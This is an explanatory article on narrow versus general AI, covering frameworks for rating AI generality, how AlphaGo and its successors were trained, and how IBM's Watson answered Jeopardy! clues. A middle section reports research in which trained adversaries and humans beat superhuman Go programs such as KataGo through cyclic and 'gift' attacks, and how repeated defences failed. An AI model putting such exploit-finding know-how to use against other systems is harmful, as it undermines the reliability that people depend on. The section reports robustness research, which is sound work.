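# Narrow and general AI: game-playing systems, conversational assistants and the gap between them

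## What do "narrow" and "general" mean when said of an AI system?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is narrow if it works in one domain, meaning one set of situations and tasks, and general to the extent that it works across many. A chess program is the standard example of a narrow system. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), if the context or task changes even a little, a narrow system usually needs a person to reprogram or reconfigure it before it works as well as it did. By this rough test, every AI system in practical use was narrow until very recently, although the founders of the field in the 1950s and 60s had wanted something closer to human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the name for this goal, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, an AI researcher now at Google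 DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001.

### The systems, and the puzzle they pose

AlphaGo is a program that DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, built to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Watson, a question-answering computer from IBM, won a televised match of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful champions.

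Apple added Siri to the iPhone in October 2011, and Amazon launched Alexa with its Echo speaker in November 2014. Both take spoken requests to set a timer, play a song or report the weather. Both began as intent-based assistants, which match each request to one of a fixed list of commands.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The model is general-purpose because people use it to translate, draft letters, write code and talk about their day without retraining it for each purpose.

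For about a decade, computers could beat the best humans at a quiz and later at Go, while the assistant on a telephone could not hold an open conversation. Almost everyone can chat and almost nobody can play Go like Lee Sedol, so this is surprising only if we expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for machines too. A columnist in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a professional society for computing, rejects that expectation for chess, arguing that the game tests skill at chess and that people took it for a test of intelligence because they believed great players had great minds. We would hesitate to call a person intelligent who could beat a grandmaster but could not carry out a simple request.

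The puzzle has changed since 2022. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists fluent conversation in many languages among the things most experts agree general-purpose AI can do. The inability to converse was a limitation of the assistants of the 2010s, and it now needs a historical explanation. The puzzle that remains in late 2026 is partly the reverse of the old one. Models that talk well about chess still play it far worse than a specialised engine, a program built only for that game, and voice assistants rebuilt on language models still get simple commands wrong.

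### How well, and over how many tasks

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes performance from generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen threshold of performance. Much of the confusion about "narrow" and "general" comes from treating the two as one quantity.

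How general a system is depends on how well it must do a task for that task to count, and someone has to choose that threshold. For example, a system might attempt ten kinds of task and do nine at least as well as an unskilled person, but only three as well as a typical skilled person. It is quite general if the threshold is unskilled performance, but covers only three tasks in ten if the threshold is skilled performance. A statement that a model "is general" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the threshold.

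Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify AI systems by performance and generality in a table. The rows are levels of performance. The "narrow" column is for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and the "general" column is for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. From Level 2 upwards, they compare a system only with adults who already have the skill in question, so they would compare its English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

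| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | about that of an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none in 2023 |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2 (makes images from text) | none in 2023 |
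| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (IBM's chess computer), AlphaGo | none in 2023 |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold (predicts protein shapes), AlphaZero (AlphaGo's successor), Stockfish (a chess engine) | none in 2023 |

The table places AlphaGo three performance levels above ChatGPT, but it classes AlphaGo as narrow and ChatGPT as general, so there is no single answer to which is more advanced. Siri and Alexa are also classed as narrow, even though they handle music, timers and weather, because their makers defined each of those tasks in advance. AlphaGo was far better in its domain than the original Siri was in its own, but open conversation was outside both domains.

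The table presents its placements as approximate, and some are open to question. AlphaGo is one row below the top, which makes sense because a Superhuman system must outperform every human and AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol. Watson's placement is harder to understand. Watson beat the two best *Jeopardy!* champions, which looks like Virtuoso performance at the game, yet it shares a cell with Siri. "Competent" perhaps suits Watson as a broader question-answering product, but it is too low for the quiz player of 2011. The ChatGPT entry describes the models of September 2023 and does not cover their successors.

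A single cell also doesn't show how uneven a general system's abilities can be, because the rating depends on performance across most tasks. Morris and colleagues say that the language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy. Researchers call this a jagged profile, meaning that ability varies widely across tasks that people find similarly hard. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in newer frontier models, which reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

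A system's level of ability also does not guarantee that users get the benefit of it. The 2023 paper rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people can, but notes that it may be only Competent in practice because most users cannot write prompts that produce its best work. This gap between model and product also matters for voice assistants, since people use the model through a microphone and a set of connected apps.

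The percentiles look more exact than they are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the step from human percentiles to levels needs further specification, and that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of tests. A percentile is easy to interpret for Go, because Go players are ranked, but it is much less clear what a median skilled adult would be at Alexa's job. Morris and colleagues concede a related gap in their measure of generality. They do not fix which tasks count, and they decline to say what share of them a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and below 100%.

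### Generality in degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the table a valuable starting point but object to its two columns because generality comes in degrees. They argue that anyone forecasting a system's economic effects, or deciding which regulator should oversee it, has to know how general it is. They propose five levels of generality above a null value (G.0) for a system that can do no task in any domain, and they rate four systems on this scale.

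| Level | What the system can do | Systems rated |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | master one specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | master a closely related set of tasks that share a structure and type of objective, such as board games | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | operate successfully across domains that call on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
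| G.4 | operate successfully across the majority of human cognitive domains | none |
| G.5 | do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks | none |

A scale with more steps between narrow and general can distinguish a self-driving car from a Go program. Morris and colleagues would probably class both as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Waymo's car a step above AlphaGo, because driving combines planning a route, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules. That seems right, since a Go program makes only one kind of decision on one kind of board.

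The objection is stronger against the table than against the definition it is based on. Morris and colleagues define generality by a "range of tasks", which can be wider or narrower, so their definition already treats generality as a matter of degree, even though their table has only two columns. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between the two, for a diverse and complex set of tasks across several domains.

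The five-level scale also has problems. Its steps are coarse. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later Anthropic model that could also operate a computer, are both placed at G.3, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the later model higher on autonomy, goal complexity and power to affect the world. The label for G.3, "multiple task domain mastery", also brings performance back into what was meant to be a measure of breadth. ChatGPT-3.5 covered many domains but had hardly mastered them, if Morris and colleagues were right to rate such models near the unskilled level on most tasks.

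AI systems can be classified more finely than as narrow or general. For example, one of the definitions collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls for a multidimensional scorecard instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The coarse distinction is enough for AlphaGo, Watson and the early assistants, provided that performance and generality are treated separately.

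### Networks, training and reward

AlphaGo and ChatGPT differ in nearly everything a user would notice, but both rely on neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and sends the output to the next layer. In a network that handles pictures, the first layers may respond to edges and the later ones to combinations of edges, such as those that form a face.

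Training sets the weights, rather than a programmer writing them by hand. In the simplest kind of training, developers start with many examples whose answers are known, such as correctly labelled photographs. The network produces an output for one example, and the training program measures how far that output is from the known answer, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many repetitions, the network usually gives good outputs for new examples too, as long as they resemble the ones it was trained on.

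Reinforcement learning is used when nobody can supply the right answer but somebody can score the result. The standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, describes it as learning how to map situations to actions "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The system observes a situation, acts, and eventually receives a reward, which is a number such as 1 for a won game or 0 for a lost one. Training makes the actions that tended to precede high rewards more likely. The reward for a game of 200 moves may arrive only at the end, with no indication of which moves deserved it, so the system needs many games to separate the good moves from the bad. AlphaGo used both methods, learning first from the records of professional games and then from games against itself.

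A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "the cat sat on the", it outputs a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Training raises the probability of whatever came next in the original document. To write, the software picks a word or fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The first stage of training uses a very large and varied collection of material and takes weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report* says this variety is why one model can do many different tasks. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, partly through reinforcement learning that rewards answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check.

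### Elo ratings

Games offer a measure of performance that conversation lacks. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the score to expect between them. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a player rated 2400 against one rated 2000. The exponent is (2000 − 2400) / 400 = −1, and 10 to the power −1 is 0.1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. The weaker player's is about 0.09. Over 100 games that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws; the formula does not distinguish them. A gap of 800 points gives an expected score of about 0.99.

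After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that the organisers choose. If K is 20, a player rated 2400 gains less than 2 points for beating a player rated 2000 and drops about 18 for losing.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool of players who have met each other or have opponents in common. An engine's rating from engine tournaments and a grandmaster's rating from human tournaments come from separate pools, so the difference between them does not reliably predict the result of a match between the two.

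## How did AlphaGo become superhuman, and how far does its skill reach?

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It relied on search, which means examining possible future moves before choosing one. Deep Blue considered its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on. When it had looked far enough ahead, it scored the resulting positions with a formula its engineers had written by hand. It then worked backwards to choose a move, assuming that each side would play the move that was best for itself. It skipped lines of play that could not affect its choice.

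### Why Deep Blue's method failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Go has far more possible games than chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives typical figures of about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, sequences in chess and about 250⁴, or 3.9 billion, in Go, and the gap widens with every further move.

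Scoring a position was at least as hard. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting the pieces. Go stones are all alike, and a group of twenty may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on whether the opponent can capture it thirty moves later. Nobody had found a formula that scored Go positions well, and many researchers thought nobody would.

The best Go programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search instead of a formula for evaluating positions. To estimate a position's value, the search plays many quick games from that position to the end, called rollouts, using partly random moves, and averages the results. It returns more often to moves that have done well so far, so it explores promising lines more deeply. Programs using this method reached the level of strong amateurs, but progress then slowed.

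### The policy network and the value network

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few moves out of 250. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, as Deep Blue's formula did in chess.

DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human players' moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. After about three weeks of training on 50 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, the network correctly predicted 57.0% of the moves in games it had not seen. The best earlier system predicted 44.4%. DeepMind also trained a much simpler network for the rollouts. It predicted only 24.2% of moves correctly but took 2 millionths of a second per move, compared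 with 3 thousandths for the full network.

A network that imitates people has learned what they tend to play, which may not be what wins. DeepMind therefore made a copy of the policy network and improved it by self-play, in which a system generates its own training data by playing against versions of itself. The reward, z, was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After each game, the training program adjusted the network's weights ρ for every move a that the network had made in a position s, according to the rule

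Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

where p(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the move. The derivative is the direction in which the weights must change to make the move more likely. Multiplying it by z makes all the moves of a won game a little more likely and all the moves of a lost game a little less likely. Because one result is applied to every move, the method works only over many games.

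In each game, the network played a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, because training against only the latest version could have taught it to beat only that one. After one day of training on 50 GPUs, in 10,000 rounds of 128 games each, the improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without using any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

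The value network learned to predict the winner from a single position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network could memorise how each game ended instead of learning what makes a position good. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play over 30 million games against itself and took just one position from each. The errors were then nearly equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. This stage took a week on 50 GPUs.

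### How the search chooses a move

During a game, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one move at a time down the tree until it reaches a position at the edge. The value network estimates how good that position is, and a rollout plays the game from there to the end. AlphaGo averages the estimate with the rollout's result and uses the average to update the record of every move on the path. The policy network then assigns probabilities to the moves available from the new position.

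The important choice is which move to follow at each step. AlphaGo picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. Q favours moves that have done well. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits.

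Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position, that c is 1, and that Q is an estimated chance of winning. A favoured move has P = 0.6, 80 visits and Q = 0.52. A neglected move has P = 0.1, 3 visits and Q = 0.50. Their scores are

favoured: 0.52 + 0.6 × 10 / 81 ≈ 0.59

neglected: 0.50 + 0.1 × 10 / 4 = 0.75

The next simulation tries the less-visited move, even though its average is slightly lower and the policy network gave it a much lower probability. That average is still unreliable because it comes from only three visits. If further simulations also return about 0.50, the bonus shrinks, and after seven more visits the favoured move is ahead again. If they return higher values, Q rises and the search keeps returning to the move. AlphaGo itself gave the bonus more weight, with c set to 5, and recorded results on a scale from −1 to +1.

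When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move its search visited most often. It can therefore choose an unlikely move, but only if that move's results stay good as the search explores it further.

This is the best explanation for Move 37, the most famous move of the match against Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo played in the second game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Demis Hassabis (2026), the head of Google DeepMind, recalls that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place. Google DeepMind's project history page, *AlphaGo*, puts the chance of the move at 1 in 10,000. If that figure is the policy network's probability, as seems likely, then the bonus for the move was tiny at first. With c at 5 and 10,000 simulations through the position, it would be 5 × 0.0001 × 100, or 0.05. A single visit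 would then have halved it, because 1 + n goes from 1 to 2. The bonus could get the move tried but could not keep the search returning to it, so the evaluations must have been high. AlphaGo chose the move because the parts that estimated who would win favoured it, even though the part that imitated people rated it as very improbable.

Lee said the move convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. Whether or not "creative" is the right word, a program that only imitated human players would almost never have played the move.

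Low probabilities can also cause the search to miss a good move. Lee's Move 78, which Google DeepMind also rates at 1 in 10,000, helped him win the fourth game. A search that gives few visits to improbable moves tends to examine such a reply late, which may be why AlphaGo was unprepared for it.

Search accounted for much of AlphaGo's strength. In DeepMind's tests on a single machine, the policy network had an Elo rating of 1517 without search. Adding a search that judged positions with only the value network raised the rating to 2177, and one that used only rollouts raised it to 2416. Using both raised it to 2890. The value network had not yet replaced rollouts, an older technique that still did better on its own.

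Silver and colleagues also found that the network trained only on human moves guided the search better than the stronger one improved by self-play. They suggest that this is because people choose a more varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network had learned to concentrate on a single best one. The self-play network was still useful because a value network trained on its games was better than one trained on games played by the network trained on human moves.

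### Match results, and what the later programs dropped

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played with less time per move. The version that played the match ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs.

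The program that beat Lee Sedol five months later had larger networks and a value network trained on games AlphaGo had played using search. It ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks.

In 2017 DeepMind removed human games from AlphaGo's training. Google DeepMind (2017) explained that for some problems human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights and learned only from self-play. It uses no rollouts, and its single network outputs move probabilities p and an estimate v of who will win.

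AlphaGo Zero's training uses search as a teacher. At each turn of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, and the share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually much better than the network's own first guess, p. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network predicts the winner z correctly. The second is small when its move probabilities match those of the search, and the third keeps the weights θ from growing too large (c here is a different constant from the one in the search rule). The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better probabilities to learn from. The original AlphaGo learned only from the final result in self-play, while AlphaGo Zero also has a target for every move, which is a large advantage when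 a game lasts 200 moves.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, using 4 TPUs while the older version used 48. A second run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games. The table gives the ratings from DeepMind's own tournament between the versions. AlphaGo Master is an intermediate program that first learned from human games and then used the new training method.

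| Program | Learned from | Chips used in play | Elo rating | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | human games, then self-play, over several months | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | human games, then self-play by the new method | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 60–0 online against top professionals |
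| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | self-play only, over 40 days | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

The ratings suggest that learning without human games was a smaller part of the reason AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. AlphaGo Master learned from human games and was still 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, while AlphaGo Zero was only 327 points above AlphaGo Master. The comparison with AlphaGo Master is rough, because that program also kept the older rollouts and hand-designed inputs. The design of the network mattered a great deal. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

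DeepMind found more direct evidence that human games limit a player. It trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human experts' moves. That network remained better at predicting them, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations they had not known. Beginners learn early about "ladders", long chases across the board that end in a capture, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

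The claim that AlphaGo Zero learned "without human knowledge" also needs some qualification. It had the full rules, which its search used to work out the position after each move. Its network was built for a 19-by-19 grid, and its training used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value.

AlphaZero, which followed later in 2017, dropped the Go-specific design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes one algorithm that learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Chess still required some changes. Pawns move in only one direction, so rotating the board changes the position. Chess games can also be drawn, so Silver (2017) scores a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. According to Hassabis, AlphaZero mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, a leading specialised engine.

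MuZero, described by DeepMind in 2020, was not given the rules. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to compute the exact position each move leads to. MuZero instead learned a model of the game from experience and searched with that, so the same approach worked for Atari video games as well as board games.

### The method transfers, but the trained network does not

AlphaZero's method applies well beyond Go. Hassabis writes that AlphaZero could master any two-player game in which both sides see the whole position. The evidence is for three such games, though it is reasonable to expect the method to work for many others. He also traces AlphaProof, which proves formal mathematical statements, to AlphaZero's combination of learning and search.

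A trained network's knowledge of Go is in its weights, which are useless for chess. The network takes a 19-by-19 grid of stones as input and outputs probabilities for placing a stone on each point, so a chess position does not fit its input. To get a chess-playing network, DeepMind had to run the training again with the rules of chess and a network suited to the chessboard. A person who takes up chess after years of Go also has a lot to learn, but can read the rules and start playing.

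The original AlphaGo was even more limited. White receives extra points in Go to make up for moving second, and AlphaGo's value network had learned only from games in which this compensation was 7.5 points. Handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones, normally use a different compensation. Silver and colleagues therefore tested AlphaGo with a non-standard handicap that kept the 7.5 points, whereas a human professional would quickly adjust to the usual compensation.

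Even on an ordinary board with ordinary rules, there are positions that programs of this kind misjudge badly.

### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo is open source and was trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. The researchers trained an adversary, a program that learns to exploit one fixed opponent, instead of trying to build a better Go player.

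Only the adversary learned during training, whereas in self-play both sides do. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and was rewarded for winning. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary's search used that network to predict KataGo's replies, rather than assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. A beginner would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so the adversary started against early, weaker versions and moved up whenever it was winning often enough.

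The first successful attack exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then usually agree on which stray stones to count as captured, but under the computer rules KataGo was trained with, an area that still contains enemy stones earns no points. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as if the game were settled, and the adversary passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

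This is arguably a technicality. Few Go players would accept such a win, and the attack worked only when KataGo searched very little. After the researchers added a simple rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games.

A new adversary, trained against the protected KataGo, found a much more serious weakness. It leads KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's own, then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring if it reacted in time, but it doesn't detect the danger. Its value network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

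Against the unprotected KataGo, this "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (search simulations) per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. KataGo lost less often with more search, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

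The adversary is a poor player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats any amateur. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle, because Elo places each player at one point on a single scale. A rating is a good summary of results against opponents who play normally, but it is little help in predicting results against an opponent looking for one particular weakness.

A person can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

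Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had not trained against. Those rates are low, but amateurs can beat the adversary, so it should not win any games against programs this strong. Human players who had learned the technique beat both programs, as well as FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent.

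I think most Go players would still call KataGo superhuman, since nobody beats it with ordinary good play. However, the definition in the table by Morris and colleagues, "better than all humans", is ambiguous. KataGo meets it if we count results against human players in general, but not if we count results against a human who knows this one trick.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, so that KataGo would learn to counter it. By May 2023, the adversary that Wang and colleagues had published won none of 50 games against the newest KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the updated program, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits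 per move, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence over a longer period and added two of their own. The first was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The second was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local test that fails on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals.

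All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries:

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's or the new program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, to May 2024 | cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
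| Nine-round arms race | cyclic, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | cyclic, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In a new kind of attack, called the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input includes the information that the recapture is illegal.

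The defences helped somewhat. The adversaries' win rates are mostly lower than the original 97%, and the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning once KataGo searched more. Finding attacks also took more computation than before, but still much less than training the defender. The separate adversary needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat, and the last adversary in the arms race needed 26%.

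The repaired programs also learned oddly specific defences. Variants of the cyclic attack differ in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences are slight to a human player, who can defend against all the variants after understanding the danger once. KataGo learned to handle the variants in its training but then lost to one that it had not trained on.

The vision transformer failed too, so Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's only opponent is a program with the same blind spot. Neither side tries to capture a large ring, because neither detects the opportunity, so the games contain few examples of the danger to learn from. If this is right, KataGo's domain is roughly the kinds of position that arise when strong programs play themselves,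 rather than all of Go. Those positions happen to include nearly everything that human players do.

The explanation is plausible but unproven, because a much deeper transformer or another design might still do better. Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different strategies, as some systems for other games do, or against many more attacks. Training against many more attacks would be difficult because it requires so much computation. In their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

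Methods that find failures with less computation would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which repeats the result on KataGo, presents MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which an existing program plays badly, without training an adversary. For Go, this would solve only part of the problem, because an attacker must also steer the game into such a position, as the cyclic adversary learned to do.

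## How did IBM Watson win Jeopardy!, and why did the success not carry over to medicine?

A Go program receives every position in the same form, as stones on a grid. Watson had to answer clues written for people, full of puns and allusions, on any subject the show's writers chose. In *Jeopardy!* the host reads out a clue, and the first of three players to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, while a wrong answer subtracts it and lets the other players try. On a few clues, called Daily Doubles, and on the last clue, Final Jeopardy, players bet part of their score instead.

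Because wrong answers cost money, a good player must know which answers to trust. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) estimated that a champion-level system would have to answer about 70% of the clues, get more than 80% of those right, and take no more than about 3 seconds over each. After four weeks of adaptation, IBM's existing question-answering program got only 13% of 500 sample clues right, and only 47% of the small group it was most confident about.

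A large database of facts would not have been enough to win Jeopardy! In 20,000 past clues, IBM's researchers found 2,500 words for the kind of answer required, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver", and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. In 2010, Watson could simply look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

### One clue, step by step

IBM's design, called DeepQA, produces many possible answers, gathers evidence for each, and estimates how likely each is to be right. Ferrucci and colleagues explain it using clues such as "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Richard Nixon, whom President Gerald Ford pardoned.

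Watson first analyses the grammar of the clue to find the focus, which is the part that the answer would replace. Here the focus is "He", and replacing it with "Nixon" gives a statement that Watson can check against its sources. Watson also looks for a word that gives the type of answer. "He" indicates little more than that the answer is a man, whereas "this maneuver" in a clue about chess rules out far more possible answers. About 12% of clues name no type. *Question analysis* (2012), a later IBM paper, describes how this stage also sorts clues into broad classes and identifies any smaller question nested inside the clue, which Watson has to answer before the main one.

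Watson next generates candidate answers. It searches a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, without web access during play. It takes candidates from document titles and from names in the passages it finds, typically several hundred per clue. For about 85% of clues, the right answer is among the top 250. If it is missing, the later stages cannot recover it. Quick tests then reduce the list to roughly 100.

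For each remaining candidate, Watson searches again with the candidate added to the words of the clue. For "Nixon", one of the passages it finds is "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 programs then score how well the evidence supports the candidate. One counts the words that the clue and the passage share, and another measures the longest stretches that match. These two programs give "Ford" and "Nixon" almost the same score because the passage contains both names. A third compares grammatical structure and scores "Nixon" higher, because the clue describes the person who was pardoned, and in the passage Ford pardoned Nixon.

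Other scorers check dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. The date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

Watson then has to combine all these scores. It first merges candidates that mean the same thing, such as "J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy", so that they share their evidence. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, tried several learning methods for the next step and got the best results from logistic regression. It turns the scores x₁ to x_M for one candidate into a confidence between 0 and 1:

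confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_Mx_M))

Each β is a weight that determines how much a score counts. IBM's team set the weights by training on about 25,000 past *Jeopardy!* questions. These produced 5.7 million pairs of a question and a candidate answer, each with 550 scores and a label for whether the answer was correct.

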